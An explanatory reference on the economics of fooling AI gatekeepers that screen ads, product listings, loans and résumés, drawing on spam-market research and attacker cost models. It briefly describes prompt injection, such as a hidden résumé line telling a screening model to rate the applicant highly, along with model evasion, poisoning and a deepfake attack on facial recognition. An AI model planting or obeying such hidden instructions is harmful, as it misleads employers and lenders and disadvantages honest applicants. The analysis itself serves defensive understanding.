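# Economic incentives and the evolution of attacks on AI gatekeepers

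## What AI gatekeepers decide and who gains by fooling them

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that approves, rejects or ranks what people submit to a company, such as advertisements, product listings, loan applications and résumés. Companies use these systems because they receive more submissions than any staff could read. Approval benefits the people who submit, since an approved ad reaches customers and an approved loan pays out cash. Some of them therefore try to get approvals that an accurate system would refuse.

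The word "attacker" covers anyone who alters a submission for that purpose, from a fraud ring running thousands of accounts to a single job seeker who lists skills they do not have. It does not cover honest tailoring. In CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Eva Chan of Resume Genius, which makes résumé-building software, advises applicants to make a job posting's keywords easy to spot in their résumés. This helps the gatekeeper reach the right answer when the applicant is qualified, but an unqualified applicant who adds the same keywords is attacking it, even though the two résumés may look the same.

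### The four gates

Advertising has the largest published numbers. An advertiser gives Google text, sometimes images, and a link to a web page. Google's AI models assess these along with the account's age, behaviour and campaign patterns, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Google then runs the ad, runs it with restrictions, or rejects it. By the end of 2025, the check was instant for most Responsive Search Ads, which Google assembles from the advertiser's headlines and descriptions. Staff review complicated cases, and members of the public can report ads that are already running.

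In 2025 Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads, restricted another 4.8 billion and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Many of these broke rules that have little to do with fraud, such as those on trademarks or alcohol. The violations Google ties most closely to scams accounted for 602 million ads and 4 million accounts, or about 150 ads per account if both counts cover the same advertisers. Google also says it stopped over 99% of the blocked or removed ads before anyone saw them. The total leaves out ads that passed every check and that nobody reported, so the figure doesn't measure what share of attacks succeed.

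Amazon verifies the identity of new sellers, then scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day. The continual scanning matters because a seller could win approval for an ordinary product and alter the page later. An approved listing can take orders at once. Amazon also screens reviews, and it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fakes in 2025. Amazon's *Our Impact* reports that the company spent more than $1 billion in 2024 and employed thousands of people, including expert investigators, to protect against counterfeits, fraud and other abuse. Manchester (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites Amazon's figure that it blocked 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before brand owners reported them. Like Google's 99%, this figure leaves out whatever nobody detected. Amazon also seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025, so counterfeiters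 evidently still expected to sell them somewhere.

Automation has gone furthest in lending. A borrower submits details of their identity, income, work and debts, and the system either offers a loan at some interest rate or refuses. Upstart (2026), a US company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, arranged 558,014 loans worth $4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It classed 91% of them as fully automated. For a personal loan, that means no one at Upstart had to step in between the borrower's first request for a rate and the arrival of the money. For car loans and home-equity credit, the definition covers only the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties can require a person to act before the money is paid out. The loans averaged about $7,600, but ranged from very small loans to large credit lines.

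The parties to *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case, disagree about what résumé-screening software decides. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". That description comes from Workday's own answers in the case, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The plaintiffs say the software rejects people. Workday says the software cannot do so without some participation by the employer, and in November 2026 it told the court that it was a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).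 Workday says employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform over roughly four and a half years, a total that includes rejections by people and by employers who had switched the AI features off.

Surveys leave it unclear how often a human reviews AI hiring decisions. In a MyPerfectResume survey reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. In the Resume Genius survey that CPA Practice Advisor covered, only 6% said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review, while 19% said it screened out some candidates using rules humans had set. Much of the gap may come from wording, since a fixed rule such as "no work permit, no interview" counts as automatic rejection under the first survey's question and as human oversight under the second's.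 In a survey reported by HR Dive, 26% of companies required human oversight for every rejection.

Estimates of how many employers use AI at all also vary. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. In June 2026, Resume Genius found that 58% of hiring managers used AI to screen résumés. SHRM's figure better represents organisations because it includes the many small ones that have no AI. Large employers adopt AI more often and receive more applications, so the share of résumés that pass through an AI system is probably well above 27%.

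| Gate | Who profits from a wrong approval | What one is worth | Can the attacker repeat it? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | Scammers, sellers of banned goods | What victims pay before the ad comes down | Yes, with new ads and accounts | People who respond to the ad |
| Listings | Counterfeiters, sellers who buy reviews | Profit on sales until removal | Yes, until the account closes | Buyers, brand owners, honest sellers |
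| Loans | Borrowers who never meant to repay | The sum lent, about $7,600 on average at Upstart | A few times per identity | The lender or an investor; any victim of identity theft |
| Résumés | Job seekers | A better chance of an interview, perhaps a salary | Across many employers, but usually for one job | The employer, better-qualified applicants |

Only the loan has a clear dollar value. A fraud ring can take out many loans using synthetic identities, which are invented people assembled from real and false details, but each new identity costs money to create. A scam ad could bring in nothing or a victim's savings, and neither Google nor Amazon publishes a typical figure for what an attacker gains by getting past its gatekeeper. A job applicant can easily send a résumé to a hundred employers (Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff against Workday, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs),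 but further offers are worth little once the applicant has accepted one.

The last column matters as much as the prices. A lender that approves a bad loan loses its own money, unless it has already sold the loan to an investor. When a platform approves a scam ad, the public bears most of the direct loss, and the platform may keep the advertising fee. This conflict of interest is central to the dispute over how Meta handles suspected scam advertisers.

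Sellers of accounts, stolen identity details, fake reviews and software for getting past checks also earn money from all four gates, without submitting anything themselves. Amazon's legal actions in 2025 closed more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams aimed at its store. A seller who collects payment in advance profits even if every customer fails. These sellers give unskilled people access to methods they could not have developed, and have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well the methods work. A large number of attempts is therefore weak evidence that attacks succeed, because some attackers have bought something useless.

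Prompt injection means placing text in a submission or web page to steer the AI model that reads it. For example, a résumé might contain a line, invisible to a recruiter, that tells the model to rate the applicant highly. Cloaking means showing a reviewer one web page and the public another.

### Errors and thresholds

A gatekeeper makes a false positive error when it rejects an honest submission and a false negative error when it approves a dishonest one. It usually gives each submission a score, such as an estimated probability that the submission is dishonest, and compares that score with a threshold to decide whether to approve or reject. With the same model and the same submissions, a stricter threshold approves fewer dishonest submissions but rejects more honest ones.

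The best threshold for rejecting a submission depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the company. Suppose approving a dishonest submission costs it L, rejecting an honest one costs it M, and the estimated probability of dishonesty is q. Approval then has an expected cost of qL and rejection an expected cost of (1 − q)M, so rejecting is cheaper when q is greater than M/(L + M). If a scam ad does $900 of damage and turning away an honest advertiser forfeits $100, the company should reject any ad with more than a 10% chance of being a scam. But if only $100 of the damage falls on the company, and it ignores the rest, its best threshold rises to 50% and many more scams get through, even though the model is just as accurate.

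Honest submissions usually far outnumber dishonest ones, so a strict gatekeeper can end up rejecting many honest ones. If 1% of a million submissions are dishonest, a gatekeeper that catches 99% of the dishonest ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones will reject 9,900 of each.

Companies worry that AI gatekeepers reject the wrong people. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% of employers said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have wanted. Google says it cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, but it doesn't give the starting number. PPC Land noted that total suspensions also fell, from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025. Google credits better precision, but fewer attackers or a looser threshold could also explain the drop.

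### When an attempt pays

An attacker's side of the calculation needs four quantities. The pass rate, p, is the share of the attacker's attempts that the gatekeeper approves. The gain, G, is what one wrongly approved submission earns. The cost per attempt, c, includes accounts, identities, labour and computing. The penalty, F, is what the attacker loses when the gatekeeper catches an attempt, such as a banned account, a lost deposit or a prosecution. On average an attempt pays when

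pG − c − (1 − p)F > 0.

Suppose a wrong approval earns $100, the gatekeeper approves 2% of attempts, each attempt costs $1 and there is no penalty. The average attempt brings in $2, so the attacker makes an average profit of $1 per attempt despite failing 98 times in 100. If the cost per attempt rises to $3, the same attack loses an average of $1 per attempt. The average cost of one success is the cost per attempt divided by the approval rate, or c/p. This is $50 at $1 per attempt, which is below the $100 gain, and $150 at $3 per attempt, which is above it.

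Penalties reduce an attacker's profit most when the pass rate is low, because the attacker pays them on nearly every attempt. In the $1 example, a penalty of $1.03 per failure turns the profit into a loss. At a pass rate of 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $98 to do the same. A large gain can make attacks worthwhile even when few succeed. If a fraudster could keep all of a $7,600 loan and faced no penalty, a 1% pass rate would justify spending up to $76 on each application, enough to pay for far more preparation than a spam email gets.

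G counts only money that the attacker keeps. Turning an approval into such money, known as monetization, can be the hardest part. An approved scam ad earns nothing if the bank reverses the victims' payments. The formula leaves out the one-off cost of developing a method, which a large operation can spread over many attempts. For a job seeker who would have applied anyway, the benefit is only the added chance of an interview. If a recruiter notices the trick, the penalty includes losing the chance that an honest application would have had.

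### Four views of where this leads

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how its terms will change. One view is that attacks on AI gatekeepers will multiply as email spam did, because even a tiny pass rate is profitable when attempts cost almost nothing. Another is that most possible attacks are never profitable, because few approvals produce money the attacker can keep. A third is that cheap AI removes the limits on attackers by doing the skilled work that used to make tailored attacks expensive. The last focuses on the gatekeeper's own profits and holds that a company tolerates abuse when stopping it would cost the company more than it saves.

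The spam view and its opponents disagree about whether the gain lasts when many people try the same attack, and about how much of an attacker's cost comes from accounts, identities and getting paid. Those who expect cheap AI to change the economics of attacks have to show that skilled labour was the main obstacle and that defenders benefit less from the same technology. If the gatekeeper's profits are the deciding factor, the pass rate is partly a business decision, and the question is who would have to bear the losses before a company chose a stricter threshold.

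## The view that attacks will multiply as email spam did

People who expect attacks on AI gatekeepers to multiply can point to email spam as a precedent. Once spam could earn money, people found ways past the filters that blocked it. Some started selling their methods, and spammers and filter makers have been adapting to each other ever since. On this view, an AI system that controls access to money will attract the same kind of trade. Email is also the precedent with the best data, because researchers observed part of the spam business from inside.

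### What spam earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, took measurements from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which sent instructions through intermediate machines, called proxies, to the worker machines that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight proxies that carried some of Storm's traffic. In the message templates that passed through, they replaced links to Storm's online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy, which recorded who tried to buy but took no payment details.

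Over 26 days, the workers behind those proxies received orders to send almost 350 million pharmacy messages. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, or about one for every 12 million messages. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they saw about 1.5% of Storm's network, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on the days it was active. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam at the active-day rate all year, it would have brought in about $3.5 million. With so few orders, chance could have moved these figures by a third. The researchers also warned against applying their purchase rate to other campaigns.

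The revenue works out to a little under $8 per million messages, or about 0.8 cents per thousand. This is pG, the average revenue per attempt, if each message counts as one attempt. The campaign would have lost money if sending cost more than this amount. The spammers' break-even cost was probably about half as much, because they typically earned a commission of 40–50%.

Hired spammers charged just under 8 cents per thousand emails at the time, so someone who hired one for this campaign would have paid more than $25,000 to earn about $1,400. Since Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were probably advertising for themselves and spending mainly on the wages of two or three good programmers. So a success rate of one in 12 million did not stop the attack, but a small rise in the cost of sending might have.

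Storm was one of many sources of customers for this kind of pharmacy. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated sales at ten businesses that advertised through spam. Online shops usually number their orders in sequence, so the researchers placed two orders at a time and subtracted one number from the other to learn how many orders had arrived in between. They estimated more than 82,000 orders a month at seven counterfeit pharmacies and more than 37,000 at three sellers of counterfeit software. Using prices weighted by the popularity of each product, they put monthly revenue at between $200,000 and $2.4 million per business, or nearly $10 million for all ten.

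These totals include orders that banks later declined, and some customers came through manipulated search results rather than email. Still, leaked accounts for one of the pharmacies, Rx-Promotion, roughly confirmed the method. They showed $609,000 of sales in 27 days, or about $58 per order by the researchers' count, compared with their estimate of $57. After refunds, card-processing fees and commissions, 44% of the revenue remained to cover the drugs, running costs and any profit.

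### Specialists and their prices

The pharmacies split the work with independent marketers, known as affiliates, who brought in customers and typically kept 30–50% of each sale. Each pharmacy supplied website templates, processed payments, shipped the goods and answered customers' questions, so an affiliate could enter the business without finding a drug supplier or a bank. Affiliates could also buy "bulletproof" hosting, on servers whose operators tolerate criminal customers. The payment step later gave defenders a way to intervene through the banks.

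CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, gave rise to an industry that sells the answers. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought answers from eight services and also signed up as workers. In one supply chain, software for opening Gmail accounts in bulk passed each puzzle to a retailer that charged $2 per thousand. The retailer's partner site paid a worker $1 per thousand to type the answers. Across the services, the median answer took 14 seconds. Typical pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010, as employers moved the work from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

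Freelance sites supplied much of the other labour. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues studied seven years of postings on Freelancer.com and classed 29% of a random sample of 2,000 as abusive. Some of the workers were also middlemen. One supplier hired others to create webmail accounts for $10–20 per thousand, while charging the equivalent of $200 per thousand on its own website.

Dedicated merchants sold Twitter accounts. Researchers working with Twitter's permission bought more than 121,000 accounts from at least 27 sellers, at $10 to $200 per thousand, according to Krebs on Security (2013). One of the researchers said in MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) that the typical price was about $40 per thousand. The research paper, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* by Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, estimated that during active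 months these merchants had registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, and that they earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from the sales.

Together, these studies give prices for much of what a newcomer needed:

| Product | Price per thousand |
|---|---|
| Spam messages sent, 2008 | Just under $0.08 |
| CAPTCHA answers, 2009–10 | $1 to $20 |
| Hotmail accounts, 2011 | About $7 |
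| Twitter accounts, 2012–13 | $10 to $200, typically $40 |
| Phone-verified Gmail accounts, 2011 | $300 |
| Phone-verified Craigslist accounts, 2011 | About $4,250 |

Specialists lower the cost per attempt (c) for newcomers. They spread the cost of developing a method over all their customers, so a beginner pays a few dollars instead of hiring a programmer. They also compete, which pushes prices towards the cost of the cheapest labour. If the spam view is right, a similar market will form around any AI gatekeeper whose approvals are valuable enough.

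The table also shows that defenders can raise these prices. Craigslist, a classified-ads site, required a working phone number for some types of ad, and an account that met the requirement cost about 600 times as much as a Hotmail account. Gmail accounts typically sold for $8 per thousand before Google began requiring phone verification for suspicious sign-ups. People in the market told Motoyama and colleagues that by 2010 Gmail accounts were hard to buy at any price. A year later, phone-verified accounts were on sale for $300 per thousand, almost 40 times the earlier price.

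List prices can understate what attackers pay, because some sellers cheat. One worker, rated 9.6 out of 10, filled the *Dirty Jobs* team's order for 5,000 webmail accounts by repeating the same 508. Only 16% of those 508 accounts worked.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Their filter scores each message by how often its words appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and blocks those above a threshold. The spammer can change the message, but every change has a cost. For instance, adding text costs effort, and removing the sales pitch makes the message less useful. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through:

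minimise the sum of Wᵢ, subject to the sum of Δᵢ ≥ g.

Here Wᵢ is the cost of change i, Δᵢ is the amount by which it lowers the score, and g is the gap between the original score and the threshold. The spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the value of getting the message through. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold, and each innocent-looking word costs $1 to add and lowers the score by 2 points. Adding three words is enough and costs $3. If a stricter threshold widens the gap to 10 points, the cost rises to $5, which deters a spammer who earns $4 from a delivered message but not one who earns $100.

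The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. After the researchers gave the filter a model of what the spammer would do, it missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adapted one missed 164. A filter's success therefore depends partly on which changes the attacker can make.

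When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to associate those words with spam. The spammer then stopped using them, so they became typical of legitimate mail again, and the cycle repeated. In the simulation, each side knew the other's costs and the spammer knew exactly how the original filter worked, which gave the spammer an advantage that real spammers seldom have.

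In a later model, described in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio looked for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. They found that the defender has to vary its threshold at random, because an attacker can stay just below a fixed one. The attacker's best response is to imitate only the kinds of honest behaviour that gain it the most. In lending, this would mean fraudsters copying the applicants who qualify for large loans.

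Both models support the claims that attackers adapt and that a larger reward justifies a more expensive disguise. Neither predicts that the number of attacks will grow, because the share of malicious submissions is an input to both. Whether attacks multiply depends on what attackers do when their pass rate falls.

### Why a better filter can bring more attempts

An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each approval, so halving the pass rate doubles the number of attempts per approval. Take an attacker who wants 100 approvals a month, each worth $100, and who pays $1 per attempt with no penalty for getting caught:

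| Pass rate | Attempts needed | Blocked | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 2,400 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 4,900 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 19,900 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

As the gatekeeper improves from a 4% pass rate to just above 1%, the attacker makes about four times as many attempts and still gets 100 approvals. Below 1%, the expected revenue from an attempt is less than its cost, and an attacker who knows this stops.

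The pattern depends on the attacker wanting a fixed number of approvals. A fraud ring that can launder the proceeds of only 100 loans a month might behave this way. If a spammer already sends as fast as possible, a better filter reduces the number of messages that get through, unless the spammer can afford to expand.

The history of spam is at least consistent with attackers expanding. When email services began blocking known spammers' addresses, the spammers moved to hijacked computers, which led to large botnets. When filters began examining the text, spammers varied their messages and sent more of them. By 2008 they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day, according to *Spamalytics*. Sales per message seem to have collapsed over the same period. In 2003 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one spammer made about one sale per 2,800 messages, roughly 4,500 times Storm's rate.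 The two campaigns sold different products, and nobody has separated the effect of better filters from that of cheaper sending, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The number of blocked submissions is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the table, blocked attempts quadruple while the attacker gets the same 100 approvals, then drop to zero once the attacker gives up. The count would also rise if a better filter caught more of an unchanged number of attacks, even though harm would be falling. Google's count of blocked ads for 2025 cannot by itself show whether scam ads cost the public more or less than in 2024.

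Other measurements are more informative. A company can estimate the pass rate by sending its own test submissions through the gatekeeper, much as the Storm researchers added their email addresses to the spammers' mailing lists to see which messages reached the inbox. Victims' losses measure the harm more directly. Black-market prices show what an attempt costs. The jump in the price of Gmail accounts is better evidence that phone checks worked than any count of rejected sign-ups.

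### Spam earned little, and filters mostly contained it

Spam can also be a reassuring precedent. Most people who use a large email service now see little of it, and even at its height the business was small. *Show Me the Money* put the revenue of spam-advertised pharmacies in the tens of millions of dollars a year, far below what the world spent on anti-spam technology. If attacks on AI gatekeepers follow the same course, they could become very common and still do limited damage.

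Defenders of the spam view can accept most of this. They predict that attacks will persist and grow in number, and neither requires attackers to get rich. Spammers earned tens of millions of dollars but forced everyone else to keep paying for a multibillion-dollar filtering industry. But defenders who make this reply must concede that attempts could grow enormously without a comparable growth in fraud, and that the main harm might come from the defence itself, including honest submissions rejected by mistake.

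A large difference in costs also complicates the comparison. Storm could send a thousand messages for less than a cent, and it needed no account with the company whose filter it was trying to pass. Most AI gatekeepers receive submissions only from people with an account, a payment method or an identity. Even at the typical 2013 price of a Twitter account, a new account for each attempt would cost 4 cents, about 5,000 times what Storm earned per message. The larger gains from ads and loans could cover that cost, but only if attackers manage to collect the money.

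The spam view holds for AI gatekeepers only if attempts stay cheap after the attacker has paid for accounts and identities, and approvals stay profitable when many people use the same method. Google and Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, have already observed attacks on AI systems, but an observed attack may be an experiment or a failure. Better evidence would be a market like the one for CAPTCHA answers, with public prices, competing sellers and repeat customers. Motoyama and colleagues learned from the owner of one answering service that 5 to 10 of its thousands of customers generated 75% of its traffic. Those few were presumably making money, but we can't assume the rest were.

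## The view that most possible attacks never pay

Spammers can stay in business with one sale per 12 million messages, but most attacks that could work on internet users never reach them. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). About two billion people were online at the time, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts. Yet by the estimates that Florêncio and Herley cite, criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. They argue that attackers who want money use only methods that are profitable on average, and that most methods aren't. If the same holds for AI gatekeepers, researchers could find hundreds of ways to fool them, but criminals would use only a few.

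### Weakest links and crowds

Security engineers often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. This fits the case of one determined attacker facing one defender. The attacker compares every way in and picks the one with the best chance of success for its cost, so the defender can't neglect any of them.

It cannot describe everyone on the internet, because there are far too few attackers to study each person's weaknesses. Attackers instead aim one method at a crowd. In a slightly simplified form of Florêncio and Herley's model, this pays when

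(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N) > 0.

Here N is the number of people attacked, pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the method, and Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person. C(N) is the cost of attacking all N people, and s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud afterwards.

Each person's precautions reduce what an attacker earns from that person, so the attacker's total revenue depends on everyone's precautions combined. Economists call this a sum-of-effort defence. It also protects careless people when there are too few of them to make an attack profitable, because then nobody runs it.

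Some people, for instance, use their dog's name as a password. Suppose learning a dog's name takes $2 of work, one name in 500 opens a bank account, and each opened account yields $400. Among a million people, 2,000 accounts are open to this attack, and together they would yield $800,000. But the attacker can't tell which 2,000 they are, so he would have to learn all million dogs' names, at a cost of $2 million.

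The service provider, by contrast, needs only its best check to work. A bank may look for logins from unusual places, transfers to strangers and sudden activity on a quiet account, and any one of these checks can stop the theft. Florêncio and Herley call this a best-shot defence, and the attacker has to beat it after getting past the crowd's precautions.

### The profit constraint and the search for targets

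Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* sets out what an attacker must do to stay in business: choose targets, gain access, and turn the access into money. The average gain, counting failed attacks, must exceed the cost (E{G} − C > 0). The cost includes finding victims and collecting the money. This is the same condition as pG − c > 0, with the penalty left out.

Herley argues that if attacks cost nothing, attackers would hit every target continuously. Spam would overwhelm all other traffic, so the actual amount would seem surprisingly small. Herley considers cost the main limit on attackers and classifies attacks by how their cost grows.

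A scalable attack, such as a phishing email or a virus, costs little more when the number of targets doubles. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets, C(2N) is much less than 2C(N). The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, usually because each one takes human effort, such as researching where someone went to school to answer their security question. A scam can also start as scalable and become non-scalable, as when a mass email leads to weeks of correspondence with each person who replies.

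Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, calculated that spamming 350 million people costs as much as spending an hour on each of 386 targets. An attacker who works by hand therefore reaches about 900,000 times fewer people for the same money. Herley argues that, to make up for this, the attacker needs targets who are worth far more than average and whose value is visible from outside.

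Scalable attacks also have a weakness. Everybody notices them, so defenders respond and other attackers copy the method. *Small World* shows that when several attackers seek victims in the same population, they always extract less in total than one would alone, and that the loss grows as victims become rarer.

The main difficulty with non-scalable attacks is finding viable targets, meaning people who will fall for the attack and yield a profit. Herley shows in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attacking everyone pays only if the viable share of the population, d, is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is now the gain from a success after subtracting that cost. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to net more than 99 times what an attack costs.

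An attacker who can't meet that condition has to pick out good prospects from signs such as address or occupation. Suppose a fraction d of people are viable targets and a fraction T of attacks must succeed. When viable targets are rare, Bayes' theorem implies that the signs must be about T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 has to succeed, T/d is 0.05/0.0001, or 500.

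Suppose a population of a million contains 100 viable targets, and 50 of them show the sign. For 1 attack in 20 to succeed, no more than 950 of the other 999,900 people can show it, or about one in 1,050. The sign must therefore be at least 526 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. (Herley's rule gives 500 because it drops a small term.) By comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms under which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among those who don't, and reaching that ratio took decades of research and millions of cases.

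Signs that identify viable targets well become much less reliable when such targets are rarer. If certain signs make a person 90% likely to be viable when 1 in 100 people are, the same signs make that person only about 0.9% likely to be viable when 1 in 100,000 are. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success nets nine times the cost of an attack. When 1 person in 10 is viable, the most profitable plan reaches 82% of viable targets. When 1 in 100 is viable, it reaches only about 34% of them, and there are a tenth as many to reach, so the number of victims falls about 24-fold. The attacker also needs many past victims to learn which signs matter, but can't find them without already knowing the signs.

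This is Herley's answer to the question about Nigerian scammers. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply leads to costly correspondence. An absurd story puts off all but the most gullible people, so those who reply are more likely to pay.

### Access is not yet money

Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password also needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and forwards the money in a way that nobody can undo. Mules often don't know what they are taking part in, and each can handle only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits this kind of theft far more than the supply of passwords does. That would explain anecdotal reports of stolen credentials on sale for fractions of a penny per dollar.

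Herley concludes that defenders can give low priority to an attack if viable targets are rare, if attackers can't recognise them, or if access is hard to turn into money. The model covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude people motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and anyone targeting one particular victim.

### The case against hardening every model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, applied similar reasoning to AI. Researchers had found many ways to fool a model with small changes to its input. The standard remedy was to train a "robust" model, which such changes don't easily fool. But training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

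Their cost-benefit model calculates how much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness. Suppose an ordinary model is right about 95% of honest submissions and wrong about every attack, and 1% of submissions are attacks. In 10,000 submissions, it makes 495 mistakes on honest ones and 100 on attacks, or 595 in total. A robust model that is equally accurate on both kinds would make as many mistakes if its accuracy were 94.05%. Robustness is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy on honest submissions by less than 0.95 percentage points, which is the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of submissions that are attacks. Robust models also cost more to train, which further weakens the case for using them.

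This calculation assumes that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that this isn't true in lending, because an honest borrower approved by mistake may repay, or a court may force them to, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same model justifies giving up 8.7 points of accuracy.

They also rated nine combinations of attack and attacker. Poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a model. Inversion means extracting the training data or copying the model. Evasion means altering a submission so that a finished model misjudges it. The columns give the attacker's knowledge of the model:

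| Attack | Can only submit inputs and see answers | Knows some details | Knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion | Solvable by other means | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

The ratings rest on the researchers' own judgement, but they are bad news for AI gatekeepers, because dishonest applicants attempt evasion and any applicant can submit something and see the answer. Raff and colleagues are somewhat reassured by tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. But a 33% success rate would still be excellent for someone trying to get a $7,600 loan.

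The researchers recommend that most companies try cheaper measures before turning to a robust model. A company can require a payment card at sign-up, check a random sample of decisions by hand, and retrain the model regularly so that old tricks stop working. In one of their cases, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million. The researchers suggested using fingerprints or registering people in person, neither of which requires a better face-recognition model.

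They make exceptions for governments, for banks and other financial institutions, and for companies whose models many others build on. They also expect the balance to shift, since fooling the model may become the easiest way in once companies fix their simpler weaknesses. The appeal of fooling a model also depends on the alternatives. Criminals targeting hospitals, for example, had little reason to fool fraud-detection models because they could use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Herley had mentioned ransomware only as one more possible strategy, so a judgement that some kind of access is worthless can become outdated.

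### When the attacker can also choose

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, treated the decision as a game. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a robust one, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. If the two models cost the same to run and all mistakes are equally costly, the defender should keep the ordinary model when

r ≤ Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

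Here r is the largest share of inputs the attacker can alter, Δacc is the accuracy the robust model loses on honest inputs, and Δrob is the accuracy it gains on altered ones. In one image-recognition example, robust training cut accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 87.3% and was worth doing only if attackers could alter more than about 17% of the images. For another set of models, the threshold was about 10%. The researchers think the real share could be as low as 1%.

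Attacking, however, is profitable when the success rate exceeds (c + F)/(G + F), a rearrangement of the profit condition from the start of this reference. If a failed attempt costs almost nothing and the reward is large, that fraction is close to zero, and a rational attacker always attacks. A company can therefore reasonably leave a model undefended even though it expects attackers to try everything they can.

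However, the game takes r as fixed. If a company leaves its gatekeeper unprotected and people hear about a trick that works, the share of dishonest submissions could climb past the point where the defence would pay for itself. A company that relies on this rule has to keep measuring the share, and can't do that by counting only the attacks it catches.

### Which attacks criminals adopt

*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) offers some of the best evidence that criminals are selective. The study covers exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Allodi joined a Russian criminal market in 2011 and lost access in 2013, when the market expelled inactive members after an arrest. Regaining access took more than six months of activity in related forums.

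Criminals concentrated on very few flaws. In earlier work that Allodi cites, the most attacked 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks in most types of software. Another study followed 20 flaws that attackers had used before the software's makers knew of them. Two were used in millions of attacks, and the other 18 in only a few dozen.

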